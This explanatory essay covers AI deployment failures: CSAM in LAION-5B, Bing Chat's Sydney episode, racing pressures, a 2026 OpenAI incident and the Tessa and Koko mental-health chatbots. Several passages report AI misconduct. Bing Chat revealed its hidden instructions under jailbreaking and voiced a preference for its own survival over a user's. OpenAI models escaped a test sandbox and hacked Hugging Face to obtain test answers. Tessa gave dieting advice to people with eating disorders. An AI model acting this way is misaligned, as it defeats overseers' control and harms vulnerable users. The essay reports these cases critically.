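The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because LAION had used a stricter CLIP threshold of 0.3 for the smaller dataset. Looser filtering may therefore explain part of the increase. The classifier also ignored the images and could misread captions. Still, the result is good evidence against the idea that bad examples become rarer as a dataset grows. It was published six months before researchers confirmed that some of the images were illegal.

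### What Stanford found

*Generative ML and CSAM*, a paper published earlier in 2023 by the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, and Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, described how people were using open image generators to produce abuse material. David Thiel, the Observatory's chief technologist, then examined the data used to train such generators.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for abuse images using digital fingerprints of images that child-protection organisations had already catalogued, so that the researchers did not have to view the images. Thiel reported 3,226 suspected items, and outside specialists, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, confirmed 1,008 of them.

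The true number was probably higher. Thiel checked only part of the dataset (SiliconANGLE, *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset*, 2023), and many of the links had stopped working by then. Fingerprint matching also misses any image that nobody has catalogued.

The confirmed items amount to about one in 5.8 million entries, but Thiel thought that they probably still had some influence on models trained on them, particularly where the dataset repeated pictures of the same victim. He cautioned that a model's ability to produce abuse images does not show that it trained on any, because a model trained on legal pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two.

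Other research makes the worry about repetition plausible. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried to make Stable Diffusion reproduce 350,000 of the most duplicated images in its training data, and obtained about 100 near-copies. The rate was very low, but it shows that the model had retained some individual pictures. A victim is harmed whether or not a model reproduces the image, because every download of it makes another copy of the abuse.

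Thiel recommended that anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B delete it or clean it with the help of specialist organisations. He also wanted companies to retire models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards, and stop distributing them where feasible.

LAION took LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline as the findings became public in December 2023, without an order from a court or regulator. In its statement on the safety review, LAION said that its datasets "offer only links to content on the public web" and that it had applied its own "rigorous filters" before release. The datasets do contain only links, but LAION had itself downloaded the images to score them, and developers had to download them to train on them. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse material unless they "took some extraordinary measures". 404 Media also found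 public chats from 2021 in which LAION's leaders acknowledged that such material might be in their data.

Possession of these images was already a crime, so LAION-5B did not lack a rule. What was missing was an effective check before release.

### The cleaned dataset, and the models it could not clean

On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, which it called the first web-scale dataset of its kind to be "thoroughly cleaned of known links to suspected CSAM" (child sexual abuse material). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, and the Canadian Centre supplied lists of known links and fingerprints. LAION removed 2,236 matching links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. These included the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. A second version, "research-safe", also left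 out most legal sexual content.

The lists covered only known abuse images, so they could not catch those that no one had reported, or harmless pictures that families had never meant to share. In mid-2024, Human Rights Watch found links to identifiable photographs of Brazilian and Australian children after looking at less than 0.0001% of the original dataset. LAION removed the links that the group reported, but nobody has done a similar search of the rest.

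Cleaning the list of links also had no effect on models that had already learned from the images. The reliable remedy is to train a new model. Stability AI had done this for other reasons in November 2022, when it trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 from scratch, according to the law firm William Fry. The company used LAION's scores to leave out most adult content. But many users preferred the older model, and in December 2023 Stanford's researchers still considered version 1.5 the most popular model for generating explicit images.

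Runway, which had released version 1.5, removed it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face around the time of LAION's re-release, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). By then people had been downloading it for almost two years, and neither Runway nor LAION could recall those copies. Gupta (2024) observed a few weeks after the Stanford study that anyone with a laptop could now set up and adapt such models with one-click tools.

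Later rules have mostly dealt with what models produce. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill to criminalise AI tools designed to generate child abuse images. That November it proposed letting approved developers and child-protection groups test whether models can produce such images, since a tester who produced one would otherwise commit an offence. None of these measures requires developers to check their training data. Several large developers, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Stability AI, promised Thorn in April 2024 that they would, but there was no legal penalty for breaking the promise.

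### The photographer's case in Hamburg

Court cases over LAION-5B have mainly concerned copyright. Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, sued LAION over one photograph. LAION had downloaded a preview of it in the second half of 2021 from a picture agency whose terms prohibited bots. Kneschke lost in Hamburg's regional court in September 2024 and in the city's appeal court in December 2025.

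According to the Federal Court of Justice's account, reproduced in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), the Hamburg appeal judges agreed that LAION had copied the photograph but found that two exceptions in German law allowed it. One is the German version of the EU's data-mining exception, which requires an owner's opt-out to be machine-readable. The agency's ban was written in ordinary language, and Kneschke had not shown that software could interpret it in 2021. heise online's *AI Training* reports that the judges thought a program able to match pictures with captions might not be able to evaluate long terms of use.

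The second exception covers scientific research by non-commercial organisations, and owners cannot opt out of it. The judges held that LAION qualified even though commercial developers could use its dataset, because open release makes results available to everyone. Kneschke was not entitled to payment under either exception.

The ruling gives companies only limited legal protection. LAION supplies only links, so a company that trains on the images has to make its own copies and find its own legal justification. But the company gets the expensive work of finding, matching and sorting billions of images for free. Critics of this arrangement worry that a non-profit can use a research exception to collect material for companies that could not claim that exception themselves.

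Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not mined data because it compared only one image and one caption at a time, while LAION's lawyer called this textbook data mining. LAION's argument seems stronger, since it repeated the comparison billions of times. The harder question is what counts as machine-readable. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, explained that the court would have to refer open questions of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, reported that the court was poised to do so. A decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

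The Luxembourg court already has a related case between a Hungarian publisher and Google. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, the court's adviser, Szpunar (2026), considered the publisher's questions about training hypothetical but discussed them anyway. He found that training involves copying, and that applying the data-mining exception to it would not conflict with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably prejudice their owners. His view would help LAION, but it does not bind the judges.

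### Getty's case in London

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in 2023, alleging that LAION-5B contained links to its pictures and that Stability had trained on them. Getty could not prove that any of the training took place in Britain, and dropped its claim about training during the trial in June 2025. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that a company can avoid British copyright law by training abroad.

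Getty's remaining argument was narrower, that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the model for download there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected it in November 2025, holding that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works, as Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* reports. Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduced its watermarks.

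A Munich court has since reached the opposite conclusion in a case against Suno, a music generator. It held that a model copies songs if users can get them back out of it, and compared this to compressing a picture as a JPEG, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The Munich test fits the technical evidence better, at least for works that a model has memorised. Under that test, Stable Diffusion would contain copies of the roughly 100 images that Carlini and colleagues recovered, but probably not of most of its training images.

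Getty took the question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court will not decide whether training itself infringes copyright, because Getty abandoned that claim.

### Would a closed dataset have been safer?

LAION's supporters can fairly reply that Birhane and Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. Schuhmann and colleagues had offered it as a first chance for outsiders "to audit and refine a dataset of this magnitude". Outsiders could not examine the data used to train OpenAI's DALL-E. A closed dataset drawn from the same web might contain the same images without the public being able to find out.

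Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in data it had gathered for AI training during 2025. Amazon said it had removed them before training and that its deliberately broad scan produced many false alarms. Amazon reported the images to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children but did not disclose where it had got the data, and the clearing house said it could not act on the reports without that information. A closed developer can therefore check its own data, and Amazon apparently did so more thoroughly than LAION had, but outsiders could not verify the result or trace the source.

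Although LAION-5B was public, Stanford did not publish its study until 21 months after the dataset came out and 16 months after the release of Stable Diffusion. The delay was much longer for NudeNet, a smaller dataset of about 700,000 images for training nudity detectors. Researchers had been able to download it since 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited or used it, when the Canadian Centre reported in October 2025 that it included more than 120 images of known victims.

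Publication also spread the abuse images that the auditors were looking for, because every developer who downloaded the full set of images made new illegal copies. The law against possessing such images also deters most volunteers from looking for them. Thiel argued that a dataset scraped from the whole web should have been "confined to a research operation, if anything". The 2024 clean-up, in which LAION matched its links against lists that specialist organisations already held, supports him. Those organisations might not have shared their lists with a little-known volunteer group in 2022, but LAION could have asked, and delayed the release if they refused.

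The case for openness is therefore a case for letting outsiders inspect the data, which does not require letting anyone download it. A developer could give child-protection groups access before training and publish a list of its sources. Few companies have a commercial reason to do this voluntarily, partly because disclosure attracts lawsuits, as Meta had already learned from Books3. Kneschke and Getty both built their cases on a public dataset. After the London ruling, Getty called for stronger transparency rules, saying that even "well-resourced companies" struggled to protect their work without them, according to BusinessCloud. Getty had spent millions of pounds pursuing one developer, which was among the easier ones to sue because its training data was public.

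## Bing Chat: how competition shaped a release

Microsoft added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its search engine in February 2023. Users exposed its most embarrassing fault in about a week, whereas outsiders took nearly two years to confirm what was in LAION-5B. Unlike LAION's volunteers, Microsoft had lawyers, a large testing staff and a written procedure for reviewing AI products. It also thought it had a rare chance to take business from Google.

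### Trials in India

Microsoft began publicly testing a search chatbot in India in late 2020, more than two years before the launch of Bing Chat. The chatbot was codenamed "Sydney" and based on earlier models, as Mollman reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023). On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained about Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. By Gupta's account, the chatbot turned rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are alone and powerless."

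Mollman could not verify the transcript, though it closely resembles what other users saw three months later. Ben Schmidt, the data specialist who found the thread, said the Microsoft representative who replied had no idea what was going on. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, but Willison (2023) links to an archived copy.

A second dispute about India concerns GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Bing Chat. In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that GPT-4 had gone through this process, but several later accounts describe a test in India before the board's review. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market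 without users knowing, report claims* says The New Yorker found that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice.

Microsoft at first denied releasing GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The New York Times later reported that the company had corrected itself. Small Bing trials had used an early version of GPT-4, and the board approved them only afterwards. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the episode in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to CryptoRank, the model posed no major risk, and Campbell's concern was that safety processes should be "followed reliably". That view seems right. The Bing trials apparently hurt nobody, but they are the best-documented case in which the two companies' main pre-release check stood to delay a product and Microsoft went ahead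 without waiting for it.

### Ten days in February

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and said Bard would reach the public within weeks. Microsoft launched the new Bing the next day as a "limited preview" with a waiting list. Microsoft said it planned to expand the preview to millions of people in the coming weeks, and that it and OpenAI had built in safeguards against harmful content.

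Testers soon found ways around Bing Chat's guardrails. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got the chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions and published them. When he later asked for its opinion of him, it called him a threat to its security and said it would probably choose its own survival over his, according to Time magazine. The chatbot could not carry out a threat, but a user could not be sure of that.

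Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, published on 15 February, gave a cheerful account of the first week of testing. Testers had given 71% of the AI-written answers a thumbs-up, but in chats of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or be "provoked" into a tone its designers had not intended. Microsoft thought most people would never see this. The next day, The New York Times printed a conversation of about two hours in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he was not happily married. HotHardware's *Microsoft Sydney AI Chatbot Offers Alarming, Dark Reply* recounts that the chatbot also spoke of wanting to steal nuclear codes.

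On 17 February, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 turns per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier text. *The new Bing & Edge*, the Microsoft post announcing the change, said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

The cap worked because it limited how much strange material could build up in what Bing sends the model. For each reply, Bing sends the user's new message, the recent conversation, some search results and a "metaprompt", Microsoft's standing instructions on how to behave. The model then continues that text. As a conversation grows long and strange, the instructions make up a smaller share of the text. Clearing the conversation restores their share but does not change the model.

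Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns per conversation and said it intended to go higher. In March it raised the limit again, to ten turns per conversation and 120 per day. By then Bing had passed 100 million daily users, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*.

### What Microsoft's review required

Microsoft's main written rule was its Responsible AI Standard, which it published eight months before launching Bing Chat (Microsoft, 2022). A product team had to assess the system's likely effects on people and society and get the required approvals before development started, then update the assessment before each new release stage. Systems that might do serious harm went to a central Office of Responsible AI. Teams also had to set measurable standards for the product, called "Responsible Release Criteria", and test against them.

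The standard is less strict about what happens when a product fails. Under the goal on human oversight, for example, a team that misses its criteria must consult the reviewers and write a plan for how "the gap will be managed until it can be closed". The rule does not require the team to delay the product. If evidence emerges that a system is unfit for one of its purposes, the team can discontinue the system, fix the problem, or stop advertising that purpose and warn customers. Microsoft could therefore have fully complied with this part of its standard and still released a chatbot with known faults.

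Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) is the company's account of how it applied the process. Testers began red-teaming GPT-4 in late summer 2022, using a version without added safeguards so that they could see the worst it would do. Other teams then attacked the Bing product itself. To measure problems at scale, specialists wrote templates for conversations likely to go wrong, and software simulating a user held those conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the results as harmful or not, using instructions that staff refined until its labels largely agreed with human ones.

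This was serious work, and few companies were doing as much at the time. But Microsoft wrote that it learned about the trouble with long chats "during the preview period", so either its simulated conversations were too short or nobody acted on what they showed. Gupta's complaint makes the second explanation harder to dismiss, although nobody outside Microsoft knows which team, if any, read it. The company did not publish Bing's impact assessment, its release criteria or the results. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI, which developed GPT-4, had warned Microsoft about the risks of rushing the unreleased model into Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

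### "A race starts today"

Microsoft's executives were open about their commercial motive. At the launch, chief executive Satya Nadella said, "A race starts today" (Michigan Public, 2023), and added, "We're going to move fast" (Goldman, 2023). Search was very profitable, and Microsoft's finance staff told investors that each additional percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue. Bass (2023) wrote that Microsoft aimed to gain ground on Google by being first with conversational answers. Because Microsoft's share of the search market was small, it had little to lose there if the answers were poor, while Google had most of the market to defend.

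Google had been under what Bove (2023) called a "code red" since ChatGPT appeared. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and on 8 February Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. Google nevertheless opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tried Bard before its release had called it "a pathological liar" and complained that it gave dangerous advice on landing a plane and on scuba diving. One wrote in an internal forum, "please do not launch". Members of Google's responsible innovation team submitted a risk evaluation in which they wrote that Bard was not ready. According to Bloomberg, the team's head, Jen Gennai, overruled it.

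Gennai disputed the implication. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with disclaimers and stronger safeguards. On either account, the people assigned to assess the risk advised against release, and their superiors released the product anyway. Executives are entitled to overrule reviewers, who may be too cautious, but users had no way of knowing about the disagreement when they signed up for the experiment.

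### The ethics and society team

In March 2023 Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team, as part of a round of 10,000 job cuts. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton first reported this in the newsletter Platformer. The team helped product designers turn the company's AI principles into features. It had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recorded meeting about that reorganisation, John Montgomery, a vice-president, told staff that Nadella and the technology chief, Kevin Scott, were applying very high pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed".

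Microsoft replied that it still had its Office of Responsible AI, and that over six years it had increased the number of people in that office and on its product teams who were accountable for its AI principles. Later figures support this. The company counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in May 2023, just over a third of them full-time, and more than 400 a year later.

Microsoft still had a safety staff of 400 after the cut, but it is less clear whether they did the same job as the team it cut, or how often product teams took their advice. Before the cut, the team had warned that Bing's image generator could harm artists by imitating their styles, and had proposed measures such as blocking the names of living artists. Former employees told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the product in several countries without those measures. Microsoft said it changed the tool before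 launch to address the concerns.

### Does a race shorten testing?

Critics of these launches argue that competition makes companies test less than they themselves would like. The argument has three premises:

1. Each company believes that it will lose customers if a rival releases first.
2. More testing means a later release.
3. A company pays only part of the cost when a poorly tested product causes harm.

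Suppose that releasing early would win a company a gain $G$ from a rival that waits, or save it from losing $G$ to a rival that doesn't. Suppose also that the skipped tests cause an expected harm $H$, and that the company pays a fraction $s$ of it. Then it does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does, if

$$G > sH$$

If both companies reason this way, neither gains an advantage and each bears $sH$ of the harm. If both had waited, they would have been better off, and so would the users who bear the rest of the harm.

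The first premise fits February 2023 very well, since Microsoft's executives stated it publicly and Google's acted as if it were true. They probably overestimated $G$. StatCounter, a web traffic firm, estimated that Bing's share of searches was less than one percentage point higher at the end of 2023 than before the launch. But the argument depends on what executives believed at the time.

The second premise is harder to test in Microsoft's case. The company began red-teaming about five months before the launch, and there is no public record of it cancelling a planned test. Competition seems to have affected the launch date and how many known problems Microsoft would accept at launch. The evidence against Google is more direct, because its own reviewers wanted to wait.

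The third premise is only partly right. Alphabet's shareholders lost heavily after a single factual error about a telescope, though some of them were presumably reacting to the prospect of losing the search market. Microsoft lost almost nothing when its chatbot threatened people, and may even have gained from the publicity. If investors punish a company for looking slow as well as for looking careless, the threat of a falling share price is a weak guardrail.

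Defenders of the launch reply that releasing a product is a way of testing it, and often the best way. They argue that a few hundred testers cannot anticipate what millions of people will type, and that it is better to find a fault while the system is weak and the audience small. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, told Axios that no company could perfect a product in the laboratory without letting people try it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Scott told Roose that problems like those in their conversation "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft (2023) was still making this case in May, when it called real-world testing "critical" to Bing's success.

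The Bing Chat case supports much of this. Testers found the fault within days, journalists publicised it, and Microsoft had a workable fix the day after Roose's article. The harm was mostly alarm and embarrassment. But Scott's word "impossible" goes too far. A Microsoft tester could have talked to the chatbot for two hours, as Roose did. A member of the public had also described very similar behaviour in November, but a company learns from early release only if someone reads such complaints.

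OpenAI's version of the defence is "iterative deployment", which means releasing models in steps and learning from each one. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company in 2025 of rewriting its history to make earlier caution look foolish. He accepted gradual release but objected to a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before slowing down, according to Fortune (2025). His point matters because release is a low-risk way to find only some faults, since a company can withdraw a rude chatbot in an afternoon but cannot undo a successful attack on somebody's computers.

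### The letter asking for a pause

If competition keeps any single company from delaying its work, one remedy is for all of them to pause at once. On 22 March 2023, the day after Google opened Bard to the public, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It described an "out-of-control race" between laboratories and called on all of them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under its proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable, and governments would impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Developers would use the time to agree on safety rules that independent experts could audit.

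More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the time it made headlines, and over 30,000 eventually did. They included the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, and Musk, who had incorporated a new AI company two weeks earlier, also signed. The institute had to remove some fake signatures.

Critics objected to the letter for conflicting reasons. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known critique of language models, argued that it focused on imagined future minds and neglected present harms, such as exploited workers and data taken without consent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, declined to sign because he considered a six-month pause far too short. Andrew Ng, a former head of Google's AI research group, said that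 only governments could enforce a pause and that doing so would be terrible policy. Others worried that Chinese developers would catch up. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

Altman's criticism was partly fair, since companies had no agreed way to determine in advance whether a planned model would be "more powerful than GPT-4". The letter also concerned training, so Microsoft and Google could have complied fully and still kept adding finished models to their products.

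No major developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as the company's existing plan. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. In September, just before the six months ran out, Anthropic published a conditional promise to halt, but it did not stop training. Governments did not step in either. The race argument predicts the companies' inaction, but that inaction is equally consistent with executives not believing that the danger was serious.

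### Testing at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in

By 2026 the laboratory was no longer reliably the safe place to find faults, though the defence of early release depends on that assumption. In July of that year, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its models, one already public and another still in testing, had escaped from an isolated test environment. According to *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking.

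Drawing on OpenAI's technical report, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff did not realise models had escaped a second time until Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it. Freedman and Hadfield write that OpenAI says it also noticed suspicious activity, and they argue that the public knew about that summer's incidents only because the developers chose to disclose them. This is clearly true of Anthropic, which found three earlier break-ins by its models when it reviewed its records, but less true of OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already announced the hack.

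In late September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in and that the company had ignored them. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks, according to Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. There were precedents. Members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush tests of GPT-4o to meet a May 2024 launch date, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal. In 2025, some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

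These reports support the second premise of the race argument better than anything in the public record on Bing, because they describe executives asking for faster tests and employees objecting beforehand. They do not prove that slower testing would have prevented the break-in, since a longer test in an equally poorly isolated environment would have given the models more time to escape. The company needed better isolation and someone watching the warnings, and hurrying made both less likely.

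OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, and adding stronger monitoring throughout development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stressed the changes were not simply a reaction to the incident. In October it dismissed three safety researchers, who said it was punishing them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and denied abandoning any safety commitment. Whoever is right, colleagues with doubts about a rushed test may now be more hesitant to express them in an email.

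OpenAI also faces a class action, which Microsoft never did over Sydney. The campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed it in San Francisco under California's computer fraud law. Duball reports that they argue OpenAI cannot excuse the break-in by pointing out that its models acted on their own.

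## Tessa and My AI: chatbots for patients and teenagers

Most of Bing Chat's first users were curious adults who had joined a waiting list. In the same months, other organisations offered chatbots to people with eating disorders, people looking for emotional support, and teenagers. A bad answer was more likely to harm these users, who were also less likely to recognise it as bad.

### A charity closes its helpline

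The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had run a helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, according to WAER's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* (2023). Five or six paid staff and two supervisors ran it with up to 165 volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders. Contacts more than doubled during the pandemic, and more of them came from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse. NEDA said the helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts and sometimes took 6 to 11 days to answer a message.

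In late March 2023 the staff notified NEDA that they had formed a union. Four days later, NEDA told them it would close the helpline and expected "a transition to Tessa", a chatbot, around 1 June. NEDA denied that the closure was related to the union. Its managers said volunteers had no crisis training and that new duties to report abuse and self-harm had raised the charity's insurance premiums. In Tech Workers Coalition's *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do* (2023), helpline workers accused NEDA of breaking labour law and leaving "a chatbot in our place".

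NEDA had good reason to change the service, since a week's wait is dangerous for someone in crisis, but this did not show that a chatbot could do the helpline's work. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that people had conflated separate decisions about the helpline and Tessa. But in an email on 31 March, she had told volunteers that NEDA would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, with Tessa as the resource.

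### What the researchers had tested

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and her colleagues began building Tessa in 2018 with money from NEDA. Tessa delivered an eight-session course called Body Positive, which the team had adapted from an older online programme. The researchers wrote the replies in advance. Software classified each user's comment as positive, negative or unclear, and picked a reply to match.

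The team then ran a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used the chatbot and half joined a waiting list. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports that after six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen further in the chatbot group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This means the average woman with the chatbot improved more than about 58% of the women on the waiting list did. The odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were also about twice as high in the chatbot group. For example, if 90 in 100 women on the waiting list had stayed well, about 95 in 100 would have done so with the chatbot. Depression and anxiety did not change.

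These are modest but useful benefits for a cheap programme. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how closely the researchers supervised Tessa before the trial results appeared. They reviewed the conversations of 2,409 users at least once a month, which took no more than 60 hours over six months. In one alarming exchange, Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, the user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated the user on the hard work. The team replaced the praise with a neutral thank-you, but acknowledged that this still did not address the user's plan to stop eating. After many such changes, they reviewed another 26,305 user comments and found only a few minor errors.

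### The upgrade

Cass, the company that operated Tessa, changed it in 2022. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that a "systems upgrade" had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. The feature let Tessa compose replies that no psychologist had written.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It suggested "healthy eating habits", and when Maxwell asked for more detail, it recommended losing weight and gave her a daily calorie deficit to aim for. Maxwell posted about the conversation and sent NEDA screenshots. Less than a day later, on 30 May, NEDA took Tessa offline, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The psychologist Alexis Conason got similar advice. About 2,500 people had used Tessa, and Gizmodo noted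 that outsiders could not tell how many had received such advice.

Rauws said the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. Thompson said Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Either NEDA had bought a feature it did not understand, or a vendor could change a charity's health service without asking. Thompson also blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot, according to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, but Maxwell had begun with an ordinary question. Fitzsimmons-Craft does not seem to have known about the upgrade, because she told NPR that May that Tessa "can't go off the rails".

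The trial provided little evidence about the upgraded Tessa, partly because the chatbot's replies had changed. The researchers had also designed the course for women who were at risk but not yet ill. During development, they screened some of the users and referred those who already had an eating disorder to other services, including NEDA's helpline. NEDA was now closing that helpline and promoting Tessa to the public, which included people who were already ill. The trial had also compared the chatbot with a waiting list, not with a trained volunteer. In earlier research on the programme that Tessa adapted, guidance from a human moderator had improved the results.

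*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to interpret comments. This blurs the important difference between choosing replies and writing them. The algorithm often chose the wrong reply, but it could not invent a diet. Fixed replies can still be unsafe. In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder charity complained that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said this text was prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it, so apparently nobody had a complete record of what Tessa could say.

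Medical-device law might have required such a record. In the United States, software intended to prevent or treat a disease can count as a device, and Body Positive was a prevention programme. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, had chosen not to apply its requirements to many low-risk health apps. In April 2020 it relaxed them further for digital psychiatric treatments because of the pandemic, and that policy was still in force in May 2023. If the FDA had cleared Tessa as a device, Cass would have had to assess whether the upgrade needed a new review. By November 2025, when its advisers met to discuss such products, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

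### Koko's experiment on people seeking support

Koko, a non-profit in San Francisco, runs an online service where people describe their troubles and anonymous volunteers reply. In October 2022 Koko let volunteers use OpenAI's GPT-3 to draft replies, which they could edit, send or reject. About 4,000 people received messages written at least partly by the model, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023).

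Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, disclosed the experiment on Twitter on 6 January 2023. He wrote that recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, but that once people learned a machine had helped write them, the support "didn't work". "Simulated empathy feels weird," he explained, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use*.

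Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress. Morris told Gizmodo that they had misunderstood. He said Koko had explained the feature when users signed up, and that each message carried a note reading "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". That is hard to reconcile with his first account, since people who saw the note would have had nothing to discover later. Even if every message carried it, recipients saw the note only after they had asked a stranger for help, and it was not a request for their consent to an experiment.

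Critics also objected that Koko had not consulted an institutional review board, a committee that protects the people researchers study. Morris said the experiment was exempt from informed consent, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Normally a board or a university office decides whether a study is exempt, not the person running it. But Koko may not have needed an exemption, because American research-ethics rules mainly cover federally funded studies and trials of products the FDA regulates. A private organisation that experiments on its own users with its own money is usually not covered.

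Tessa's designers, by contrast, had approval from Palo Alto University's board for their development study. That approval covered their research but not the service that NEDA and Cass later ran. The rules therefore protected users best while Tessa was a small, closely watched study.

### The case for chatbots in mental health

Chan and colleagues note that fewer than one in five people who develop an eating disorder receive treatment. For most of the others, the alternative to a chatbot is no help. A chatbot can support thousands of users with a few hours of transcript review, whereas NEDA's volunteers could not keep up with demand.

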